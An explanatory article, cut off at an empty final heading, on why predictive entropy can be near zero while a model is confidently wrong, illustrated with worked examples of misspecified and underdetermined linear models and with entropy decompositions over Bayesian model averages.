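# Why predictive entropy fails as a measure of model uncertainty when data noise is low

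## What do predictive entropy and model uncertainty mean?

Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outcomes for one input. Practitioners often use it to judge how far to trust a prediction, treating high entropy as a sign of a guess and low entropy as a sign that the answer is safe to use. Model uncertainty is ignorance about which function turns inputs into outputs. The two often rise and fall together, so people mistake one for the other, but they are different quantities, and one can be high while the other is low.

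Suppose two forecasters each give the probability that their own coin will land heads. The first has tossed her coin many thousands of times and knows that it is fair. The second has never seen his coin and has no idea which way it leans. Both answer 50%. Their forecasts have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the probabilities, even though only the second forecaster is uncertain about his coin's bias.

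*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) works through this case. Let α be the coin's true chance of heads. The tester assigns probability 1 to α = ½, while the newcomer treats every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each forecast is the forecaster's average of α, which is ½ for both. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already objected to treating the two situations as the same, arguing that not knowing the chances is different from knowing that they are equal.

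After three heads in a row, the tester still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, while the newcomer moves to 80%, the average of α after reweighting its possible values by how well they predicted the three heads. This difference matters when a forecaster may decline a bet or postpone it to examine the coin. It doesn't matter for a single bet that neither forecaster may refuse, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that Bayesians often argue this way against drawing the distinction at all.

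### Entropy, log loss and calibration

For one input x, a model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities p(y | x) that it gives to the possible outputs y. The Shannon entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and an output with probability zero contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A 50/50 forecast has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes allow. A 99/1 forecast has 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats, about a twelfth as much. A forecast that puts everything on one outcome has none.

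Predictive entropy is the same whichever outcome receives the 99%. A forecast of 99% heads and a forecast of 99% tails both have an entropy of 0.056 nats, but for any coin, at least one of them is far from the coin's true probabilities.

A forecast has to be checked against what happens, usually with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 99% heads has a log loss of 0.010 nats if the coin lands heads and 4.605 if it lands tails. If heads has a true frequency a and the forecast is q, the average loss is −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q), which is smallest only when q = a. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) prove this in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* and point out that minimising this loss is also the standard way to train a classifier.

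*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) restates an older result from decision theory, that the entropy of a forecast is the average log loss it would incur if outcomes really followed the forecast. Entropy is therefore calculated from the forecast alone, without using the actual outcomes. Suppose a forecast gives a coin a 99% chance of landing heads. If the coin does land heads 99 times in 100, the average log loss is 0.056 nats per toss, which equals the forecast's entropy. If the coin is fair, the average loss is 2.31 nats per toss, about forty times as much, but the entropy is still 0.056 nats.

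Calibration is a weaker test than log loss. A classifier is calibrated over a given set of cases if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a stated probability of 80% are right. This is a property of groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about a single case. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a classifier that is right in 90% of all cases can achieve perfect calibration by attaching a probability of 90% to every answer, even for inputs on which it always fails.

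### When the output is a continuous quantity

A model that predicts a length or a temperature gives a probability density in place of a list of probabilities. The corresponding measure is the differential entropy,

h = −∫ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) dy.

It looks like Shannon's formula with an integral for the sum, but it behaves differently. A density can be greater than 1, so its logarithm can be positive and h can be negative. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prediction with standard deviation σ the integral gives

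h = ½ ln(2πeσ²).

At σ = 1, the differential entropy h of the bell curve is 1.42 nats. It passes zero near σ = 0.24, and every further tenfold cut in σ lowers it by another 2.30 nats, so h goes to minus infinity as σ approaches zero. The entropy does not depend on the predicted mean, so shifting the whole curve away from the truth leaves it unchanged.

Differential entropy also depends on the units. The same Gaussian prediction, with a standard deviation of one centimetre, has an entropy of 1.42 nats if lengths are in centimetres and −3.19 nats if they are in metres. "Near-zero entropy" therefore has no fixed meaning for a density, and the entropies of two predictions can be compared only if both use the same units.

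The phrase does have a strict meaning for discrete outputs, and for continuous ones after rounding. Take an instrument that reads to the nearest millimetre and a prediction with σ = 0.1 mm. If the predicted mean sits on a mark, practically all the probability falls on one reading, and the Shannon entropy of the reading is about 0.00001 nats. (If the mean sits exactly halfway between two marks, the entropy is about ln 2 however small σ gets, so rounding brings an oddity of its own.)

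### Data noise and model uncertainty

Data noise is the spread in true outputs for a fixed input that would remain even if we knew the true function. Researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for dice. For a fair coin, the tester's predictive entropy of 0.693 nats comes entirely from data noise, so studying the coin further can't reduce it.

Predictive entropy is a property of a model's prediction, and it matches the noise in the data when the predictive distribution is the true one. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this in general. They also blame the aleatoric–epistemic vocabulary for the confusion, because researchers have used "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the entropy of the process that generated the training data and the average entropy of a model's own predictions. This is a good reason to use "noise" only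 for the data and to treat a fitted model's entropy as at most an estimate of that noise.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function generates the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili will give each answer a 50% probability, which has the same entropy, 0.693 nats, as the tester's prediction for her coin. But the data noise here is zero because the word has a settled meaning, so looking it up in a dictionary reduces the entropy to zero.

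Model uncertainty has two parts, which correspond to gaps between three functions: the true function, the best approximation to it within the model class (the set of functions the chosen kind of model can represent, such as all straight lines), and the function that training produced from limited data. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty, due to limited data, about which member of the class is best, so the trained function may differ from the best one available. Misspecification means that no member of the class matches the true function, so even the best one differs from it. For example, no straight line matches a curved relation.

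Authors define "model uncertainty" differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for doubt about the model class, and call doubt about which model in that class is best "approximation uncertainty". Mucsányi and colleagues use it for all epistemic uncertainty, and this wider sense is the useful one for examining what entropy leaves out.

Most of the technical literature then sets misspecification aside. Mucsányi and colleagues define it but leave it out of the rest of their book. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, assume that the model class contains the truth and describe the assumption as common and often necessary. Because a large neural network can represent an enormous range of functions, Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it safe to assume that the best available function is close to the true one and that the remaining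 uncertainty comes from a shortage of data. But training cannot find every function a network can represent. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can express from the "effective" set that a given optimiser can find with given settings and data. If the true function lies outside the effective set, training cannot find it, just as fitting a straight line cannot recover a parabola.

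Model (epistemic) uncertainty is better defined as uncertainty about the unknown function than, as is popular, as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the popular definition. Every training example has the input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. At the input 1, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label. The uncertainty about that label is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. One example at input 1 would reveal the bit, but no number of further examples at input 0 would give any information about it. Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on where the data comes from.

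### How the choice of inputs moves the boundary

Whether something counts as noise or as ignorance also depends on the model's inputs, because a missing input can make something unknown look like noise. Suppose a lamp lights whenever two switches are in the same position, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The lamp is on half the time whatever the left switch's position, so for a model that receives only that position, the correct forecast is 50/50 and the data noise is 0.693 nats. For a model that receives both positions, the noise is zero, because together they determine whether the lamp is on.

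Mucsányi and colleagues give a less artificial example, using images of handwritten numbers with a part covered up. When the strokes that distinguish them are hidden, a "41" and an "11" may look alike, and assigning them equal probability can be correct. This uncertainty disappears when the full image is visible.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction between data noise and model uncertainty makes sense only for a given set of inputs, outputs and candidate functions. They add that extra input features generally reduce data noise but raise model uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. In the lamp example, a model with two inputs has to learn how the switches combine, while a model with one has little to learn. Adding inputs therefore tends to move a problem towards low noise, where most of the possible error comes from model uncertainty.

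### One fitted model or an average over many

Predictive entropy can mean two different quantities. One is the entropy of a single fitted model's predictions. The other is the entropy of the average of many models' predictions, with each model weighted by its posterior probability. The posterior is the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues call the entropy of the average the current standard measure of predictive uncertainty, but note that predicting with one given model is the standard case in machine learning. The exact average is infeasible to compute for large models, so people average over a sample of models, often an ensemble of separately trained copies.

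After the newcomer's coin lands heads three times in a row, the single value of α that fits the data best is 1. A model with that value predicts heads with certainty, so its entropy is zero. Averaging over all values of α instead gives heads a probability of 80%, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from committing to one hypothesis. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* that fixing a hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty from the calculation, and the remaining entropy measures only the noise that the hypothesis implies. We can split the entropy of an averaged prediction into a noise term and a term for disagreement between the models, although it is harder to say how much of the epistemic uncertainty the second term captures.

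### Where people use entropy as a sign of certainty

Predictive entropy is easy to compute for any classifier that outputs probabilities, because the formula needs nothing else, and it remains widely used. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) describes measures derived from Shannon entropy as a popular family of techniques.

A system can use predictive entropy to decide when to abstain, answering when entropy is low and handing the case to a person when it is high. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested uncertainty measures this way on forests of 50 decision trees. They had the classifier refuse a growing share of cases, starting with the least certain, and plotted its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rises with the share refused if the measure is informative and stays flat if refusals are random. They chose this indirect test because ordinary data sets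 contain no true uncertainty values to compare with.

Entropy is also used to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as night scenes for a driving system trained mostly on daytime videos. In active learning, where a person labels only the examples expected to help the model most, high entropy is a common reason to pick an example. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that this can waste the labeller's time, because an input may have high entropy due to noise, which no label will reduce. With language models, researchers use entropy to detect fabricated answers. One version, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question.

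The warning about active learning concerns cases where entropy is high but model uncertainty is low. The opposite error, low entropy despite high model uncertainty, is more dangerous when entropy is used to decide whether to abstain or flag a case, because the case passes through without review. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The neural network EfficientNet wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and another "stone wall" with 88%.

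## How can a linear model have almost no entropy and still be wrong?

Tracing exactly how a large network such as EfficientNet becomes confidently wrong about a photograph is hard, but much smaller models make the same kind of error, and we can work through their errors by hand. In the curve example below, no straight line matches the true function. In the two-input example, a linear model does match the true function, but the training data isn't enough to identify that model.

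### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. The training points lie exactly on the curve, so there is no data noise. The model class is the set of straight lines y = a + bx, and least squares picks the line that minimises

∫₀¹ (x² − a − bx)² dx.

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations,

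a + b/2 = 1/3 and a/2 + b/3 = 1/4,

with the solution b = 1, a = −1/6. The best line is y = x − 1/6.

The line accounts for 94% of the variance in y, which is a good fit by ordinary standards. It is 0.167 below the curve at both ends of the interval and 0.083 above it in the middle, and it crosses the curve near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79.

A line gives only one number for each input, so a predictive distribution also needs a spread. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on the line, with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. Suppose the modeller knows that the instrument measuring y has a standard error of 0.001 and uses that figure for σ. (Estimating σ from the line's own errors would give a wider spread, but still a constant one.) The differential entropy of every prediction is then

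h = ½ ln(2πe × 0.001²) = 1.42 − 6.91 = −5.49 nats.

The input x does not appear in this formula, so the entropy is −5.49 nats at every input. The line is right at x = 0.21 but off by 83 standard deviations at x = 0.5. At x = 3, well outside the training range, the line gives 2.83 and the true value is 9, an error of 6.17, or more than 6,000 standard deviations.

The problem remains if we round the outputs to the nearest 0.1, which rules out negative entropy. The prediction at x = 3 then puts practically all its probability on the reading 2.8, because the nearest rounding edge, 2.85, is almost 17 standard deviations from the predicted mean. The Shannon entropy of the rounded prediction is zero to more than fifty decimal places, even though the true reading is 9.0. The rounded entropy is below roughly 0.01 nats at about 94% of inputs. At the rest, the line passes very close to a rounding edge,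 which is unrelated to whether the line is accurate there.

The modeller's mistake was to treat the accuracy of the instrument as the accuracy of the whole prediction. Statisticians who fit scientific models to measurements have long studied this mistake. In *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan use a linear model of a "simple machine" to show that ignoring the gap between model and reality can make both the estimated parameters and the predictions biased and overconfident. The slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) write out the amended model as

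z = βx + δ(x) + ε,

where ε is measurement error and δ(x) is an unknown function that stands for whatever the line misses. With that term included, predictions inside the range of the data came out right, although recovering the true parameters also took realistic prior assumptions about δ. The predictive distribution in the curve example amounts to assuming that δ is zero everywhere.

The training data are enough to show that this assumption is false, even without a measurement at x = 3. If the line were correct, its errors on the training points (the residuals) would be no larger than about 0.001. Their average square is 1/180, about 5,600 times the assumed variance σ² = 10⁻⁶, and a plot would show an obvious pattern, with the curve above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The entropy doesn't change, because it depends only on σ, which the modeller fixed without looking at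 the residuals.

### Two inputs that were always equal

The second example has no residuals to plot. Imagine two thermometers that hung side by side throughout training and always gave the same reading, although only the first one measures the temperature that matters. The truth is y = x₁, every training example has x₁ = x₂, and again there is no noise. The model is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

When both thermometers read t, the model predicts (w₁ + w₂)t and the true output is t. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore fit every training example perfectly, including the true weights (1, 0) as well as (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2).

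A single fitted model uses only one pair of weights. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest w₁² + w₂² among the pairs that fit, and here that is (½, ½). A modeller can get this solution without choosing it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) recalls the known result that gradient descent on a least-squares problem with too few data to determine the weights reaches the minimum-norm solution if all weights start at zero. With two inputs, the gradient on a training example is a multiple of its inputs (t, t), so each step changes both weights by the same amount. The weights therefore stay equal, and the only equal pair that adds up to 1 is (½, ½).

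The fitted model is thus y = (x₁ + x₂)/2, with zero training error. If we move the second thermometer somewhere colder, so that the inputs are (1, 0), the model predicts 0.5 but the truth is 1. With σ at 0.001, as before, the entropy is −5.49 nats and the prediction is 500 standard deviations off. The error is always half the difference between the two inputs, so a difference of only 0.01 puts the prediction five standard deviations from the truth.

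Had gradient descent started from the weights (0, 1), it would never have moved, because those weights already fit the data. The prediction at (1, 0) would then have been 0. Had it started from (1, 0), the prediction would have been 1, which is correct. All three models have the same training error and the same entropy. (A Bayesian treatment would keep the whole family of fitting weights instead of a single pair.)

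The problem here is missing data. Unlike in the curve example, the model isn't misspecified, because the true function belongs to the model class. The residuals are all zero, so the training set gives no sign of the problem. Testing on held-out examples wouldn't reveal it either, because they would also have x₁ = x₂. A million more examples of the same kind would leave the weights just as undetermined, as in Young's case of the hidden bit, but a single example in which the thermometers disagree would help.

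### When a straight boundary separates the labels

In both examples so far, the modeller chose the small σ by hand. A linear classifier can reach near-zero entropy through training alone.

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum u of the inputs and turns it into a probability for the positive label, 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At u = 0 the two labels are equally likely and the entropy is 0.693 nats. The entropy falls as u moves away from zero in either direction.

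Suppose x is the amount of water a houseplant gets each week, in decilitres above or below what it needs. In the training data, the plants at x = −1 died and the plants at x = 1 lived. The model is u = wx, with a single weight w. Its average log loss on the training data is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.313 nats at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. A larger weight always lowers the loss, so no finite weight is best. The predictive entropy at x = 1 also falls, from 0.58 nats at w = 1 to 0.04 at w = 5 and 0.0005 at w = 10.

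The same thing happens whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear boundary gets every training label right. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) then drives the training loss to zero and the length of the weight vector to infinity. The length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the training points nearest the boundary, taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the size of u and makes the probability of the wrong label about ten times smaller.

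The direction of the weight vector, meanwhile, converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The predicted label depends only on the direction, so accuracy stops changing once the direction has settled, but entropy also depends on the vector's length. Two people could train the same model on the same data, reach almost the same boundary and report very different entropies because one of them trained for longer.

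A linear model with at least as many parameters as training examples can usually separate even quite noisy labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, assuming Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model. If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the log loss on new cases grows without bound, and the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. The entropy goes to zero even though the labels are noisy, so here it isn't even a good estimate of the data noise.

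Stopping training early prevents this. Wu and colleagues show that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows. Their stopping rule uses the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so they present the result as a guarantee for optimally tuned training. A penalty on the squared weights similarly keeps the weights finite and the entropy near the training data at a sensible level.

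Finite weights don't help much far from the training data. Suppose the modeller holds w at 1 in the houseplant model. A plant that gets 20 decilitres more than it needs has u = 20, so the model predicts that it will almost certainly survive, with an entropy of about 0.00000004 nats. But the plant drowns. The training data contained no overwatered plants, and the model's predicted chance of survival keeps rising with more water.

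Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network shares this behaviour. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions and is exactly linear within each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the classes' scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between them grows without limit and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes' scores have identical slopes. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, only makes it happen farther from the origin. The theorem needs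 unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite result for networks built from radial basis functions, each of which responds only near one training point. Far from the data, all the responses fade to zero, so the classes get almost equal probabilities and the entropy is close to its maximum. A ReLU network and a radial basis network could therefore agree on every training example, yet at the same distant input the ReLU network could have almost the lowest possible entropy and the radial basis network almost the highest. Neither network has any data there, so the difference comes from the shape of the functions each one uses.

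### The loss a model implies and the loss it incurs

The same explanation covers all these cases, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives it for loss functions in general. For log loss, let q be the model's predictive distribution at some input and p the true distribution of outputs there. If outcomes followed q, the average log loss would be −Σ q ln q, which is the predictive entropy H(q).

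Real outcomes follow p, however, so the average loss that the model actually incurs is

−Σ p ln q = Σ p ln(p/q) + H(p).

Bickford Smith and colleagues call the first term on the right the discrepancy. It is usually known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. It is zero only when q = p. They call the second term the data dispersion, which is the data noise measured in nats. The predictive entropy H(q) is not part of this sum. It equals the sum when q = p, but otherwise it can be higher or lower.

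For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and standard deviation s, the log loss on an outcome y is

½ ln(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²).

If outcomes follow the prediction, (y − m)² averages s², the second term averages ½, and the total is the familiar ½ ln(2πes²). If outcomes instead scatter around a different mean μ with the same standard deviation s, then (y − m)² averages s² + (μ − m)², and the average loss goes up by

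(μ − m)²/(2s²).

In the curve example at x = 3, suppose the instrument's readings scatter around the true value of 9 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The model's own distribution implies an average loss of −5.49 nats, but its prediction is centred on 2.83, and this error adds 6.17²/(2 × 0.001²), or about 19 million nats.

The failure is worst when the assumed noise is low because the extra loss has s² in its denominator. With s = 1, the entropy would be 1.42 nats and the same error of 6.17 would add 19 nats of loss. Each tenfold cut in s lowers the entropy by 2.30 nats and multiplies the extra loss by 100.

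The loss is enormous largely because the Gaussian has thin tails. A Cauchy distribution with its scale set to 0.001 has much heavier tails, an entropy of −4.4 nats and a loss of 11.7 at x = 3. This loss is far smaller, but the entropy still doesn't indicate it, and the prediction is no nearer to 9.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the gap between the two losses has an even simpler form. Let q be the predicted probability of heads and a the true frequency. Subtracting the entropy from the average loss leaves

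(q − a) ln(q/(1 − q)).

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this formula. The gap between entropy and loss is the error in the probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the forecast. For a 50/50 forecast the factor is zero, because the loss is 0.693 nats whatever the outcome, which equals the entropy. At 99% the factor is 4.6, and at 99.99% it is 9.2. The same error in the probability therefore produces a wider gap at low entropy than at high entropy. In logistic regression the factor is u, the weighted sum that training on separable data pushes towards infinity. If the true probability of a label is less than 1, the gap grows without limit as u grows, which explains Wu and colleagues' unbounded loss on noisy labels.

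Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, approach the gap from the other side. They draw outcomes from the model and score them with the true probabilities, which gives

−Σ q ln p = Σ q ln(q/p) + H(q).

Here the predictive entropy does appear, as one term in a larger total. For a single fitted model, it is the only term on the right-hand side that we can calculate without knowing p. Alamri and colleagues interpret the other term as a measure of how far the model hallucinates. That term becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to something that cannot happen. At x = 3 it is again about 19 million nats.

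Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that entropy can serve as an estimate of the loss a model will incur. When the model is meant to approximate the true distribution, predictive entropy is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, but that expectation is taken under the model's own distribution over its parameters. If that distribution is wrong, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

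Predictive entropy can also be high where the model is right. One of the paper's examples fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves, to two points of the S-shaped function tanh, at x = −2 and x = 2, with a noise variance of 0.01. Halfway between them, at x = 0, the model predicts 0 by symmetry, which is exactly right. The predictive variance there is about 0.97, but the average squared error is only the noise variance, 0.01. Someone who used the spread of the prediction to decide when to abstain would discard a correct answer.

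### A correct model with the same entropy

Low entropy does not indicate that a model is wrong. Suppose the true relation were y = x − 1/6. Least squares would return the same line as in the curve example and, with σ again at 0.001, the entropy would still be −5.49 nats at every input. But the prediction of 2.83 at x = 3 would now be right, and the average log loss on the instrument's readings would be −5.49 nats, equal to the entropy.

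| Truth | Input | Prediction | True value | Entropy (nats) | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | x = 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 | −5.49 | −5.49 |
| y = x² | x = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −5.49 | about 3,470 |
| y = x² | x = 3 | 2.83 | 9 | −5.49 | about 19 million |
| y = x₁ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −5.49 | −5.49 |
| y = x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −5.49 | about 125,000 |

When training points cover the whole interval, the residuals show whether the true function is a line or a curve, but with few enough points they can't. Suppose the only two training inputs were the places where the line crosses the curve, near 0.21 and 0.79. Both functions would then produce identical data and identical fits, with residuals of zero. Any number calculated from the fitted model and its training data would also be the same, although at x = 3 the line gives 2.83 and the curve gives 9.

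On real data, linear models can also estimate their own losses well. Gollakota and colleagues tested this on two public data sets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. They trained several kinds of classifier, then trained other models to predict each classifier's loss on each case. They compared these predictions with the loss implied by the classifier's own probabilities. They used squared error, so the implied loss for a predicted probability q is q(1 − q), which, like entropy, is highest at 50/50 and zero at certainty.

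A neural network trained to predict a classifier's loss had almost no advantage over the baseline when the classifier was well calibrated, as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were on these data. This held even within subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. The advantage was larger for poorly calibrated classifiers, such as naive Bayes and support vector machines, and grew with the calibration error. According to the paper's theory, this is because a loss predictor can beat the baseline only where the classifier's probabilities are systematically off for an identifiable group of cases.

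That is good evidence that a linear classifier's estimate of its own loss is reliable when new cases resemble the old ones. It doesn't apply to the overwatered plant or the separated thermometers. The minimum-norm model in the two-input example would also pass such a test perfectly on cases with x₁ = x₂, but its prediction at (1, 0) is off by 500 standard deviations.

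## Does averaging over many plausible models make entropy show model uncertainty?

The models that failed in these examples were all single fits, so their predictions did not reflect the other models that the data allowed. If we instead average the predictions of all the plausible models, the average is spread out and has high entropy where the models disagree. This solves the thermometer problem. It barely helps with the straight line fitted to a curve, because there the plausible models all agree on the wrong predictions.

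### How the entropy of an average splits in two

Take a set of models in which model k has posterior probability πₖ and gives the predictive distribution pₖ for some input. The averaged prediction is p̄ = Σ πₖpₖ, with entropy

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y) = Σₖ πₖ [−Σ pₖ(y) ln p̄(y)].

The bracket is the average log loss of p̄ when outcomes follow model k. Like any average log loss, it equals the entropy of the distribution that generates the outcomes plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

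H(p̄) = Σₖ πₖ H(pₖ) + Σₖ πₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄).

The first term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The second term measures how far those predictions lie from their average, and is zero only if they all agree. It is the mutual information between the output and the choice of model, so it equals the average amount by which seeing the output would reduce the entropy of the posterior. Researchers usually read the average entropy as an estimate of the data noise and the mutual information as a measure of parameter uncertainty.

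For the forecasters with their coins and the person guessing a Swahili word, the split gives these values in nats:

| State of knowledge | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who knows the coin is fair | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Newcomer before any toss | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Newcomer after three heads | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Guesser who knows the word has one fixed meaning | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

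Total entropy can't tell the tester from the newcomer or the guesser, but mutual information can.

The split became popular through active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) looked for the input whose label would reduce the posterior's entropy the most on average. Calculating this directly means updating the posterior for every candidate input and possible label, and measuring entropy in a parameter space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could calculate the same quantity from the outputs, as the total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The rule picks inputs on which the plausible models are individually confident but contradict each other.

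An older rule for choosing which inputs to label used only the total entropy. Houlsby and colleagues note that this works for regression with the same noise everywhere, because the models' average entropy is then constant. In classification, the rule wastes labels on inputs that are noisy or close to the decision boundary.

According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the interpretation of the two terms as two kinds of uncertainty comes from Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and a 2017 follow-up by Gal and others, which tied the idea to this formula. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied the split to continuous outputs, using differential entropy instead of Shannon entropy, and gave a parallel split for variances.

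They also tested whether the split helps by having a Bayesian neural network choose its own training data over 150 rounds in three simulated problems, using either mutual information or total entropy. Where the noise varied with the input, choosing by mutual information gave a log loss of 1.79 on test data, against 1.92 for total entropy (lower is better). On a simulated system with more irregular noise, mutual information gave −1.18 and total entropy −0.57. In the remaining problem, total entropy and mutual information rose and fell together, and the results were almost the same (2.04 and 2.06).

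### Why a total near zero leaves nothing to split

When the outputs are discrete, no probability exceeds 1, so no single model's entropy is negative and neither is the models' average entropy. Mutual information is the total entropy minus that average, so it can't exceed the total. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) explain the same bound in *Looking at the posterior* by noting that sharp predictions that disagree must have a broad average, so high mutual information implies high total entropy.

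This rules out one hope for confident errors. If the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.01 nats, its mutual information is somewhere between 0 and 0.01, and splitting the total can't uncover a large hidden uncertainty. (The same arithmetic lies behind the claim that entropy works best at low noise, because if every plausible model is nearly noiseless, the total is almost pure disagreement.)

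The overwatered houseplant illustrates the bound. Suppose ten plants at x = −1 died, ten at x = 1 lived, and we average over all values of the weight w, starting from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. The predicted survival probability for a plant at x = 20 is then about 99.999%, with an entropy of roughly 0.0001 nats. That is far more than the single model's 0.00000004, but still low enough for any sensible threshold to classify the prediction as certain. The data nearly rule out negative values of w, and every value makes survival either rise or fall steadily with water, so no model in the class can represent plants dying from both too little and too much water.

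Other measures of disagreement can exceed the total entropy, which mutual information cannot. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that mutual information compares each model with the averaged prediction as if the average were the truth, even though there may be no plausible model that predicts anything like it. They instead average the divergence between all pairs of models, which gives a value never smaller than the mutual information. Suppose 99 of 100 models are sure that a picture shows a cat, one is sure that it shows a dog, and each gives the other animal a probability of one in a billion. The total entropy and the mutual information are both 0.056 nats, while the average pairwise divergence is 0.41. But this measure still can't reveal model uncertainty unless at least one model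 disagrees with the others, and the proposal assumes that the model class contains the truth.

### Averaging over linear models

For linear models with Gaussian noise, we can average over models exactly. Let y be wᵀx plus noise with standard deviation σ, and let the prior over the weights w be a Gaussian centred on zero. The prior's precision matrix Λ is the inverse of its covariance, so high precision means a narrow prior. The matrix X holds the training inputs, one per row.

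The logarithms of the prior and of the likelihood are both quadratic in w, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto show. Adding them adds the quadratic coefficients, which are Λ for the prior and XᵀX/σ² for the data. The posterior is therefore another Gaussian, with covariance

Σ = (Λ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹.

At a new input x, the plausible models' predictions wᵀx have a variance of xᵀΣx. Each model also expects noise of variance σ² around its own prediction, as course notes from the University of Edinburgh set out, so the averaged prediction is a Gaussian with variance

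σ² + xᵀΣx.

These are the two parts of the variance split that Depeweg and colleagues use. The average entropy of the single models is ½ ln(2πeσ²), and subtracting it from the entropy of the average gives the mutual information,

½ ln(1 + xᵀΣx/σ²).

How xᵀΣx behaves at low noise depends on what the training inputs cover. Give the prior the same precision λ in every direction, and let x be a step of length 1 along one of the principal directions of the training inputs. If s is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs in that direction, then

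xᵀΣx = 1/(λ + s/σ²) = σ²/(λσ² + s).

In a direction that the data cover, s is positive, and for small σ the expression is close to σ²/s. Both parts of the variance then shrink in proportion to σ², so the entropy falls without limit as the noise goes to zero. The mutual information approaches ½ ln(1 + 1/s), because it depends only on the ratio of the two parts. In a direction that the data don't cover, s is zero and the variance stays at 1/λ, its value before training, however small σ becomes and however many examples we add.

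The training outputs don't appear in Σ, so with σ and the prior fixed, the spread of the plausible models depends only on the training inputs. It would be the same if the outputs lay on a line, on a parabola or anywhere else.

### The thermometers and the curve again

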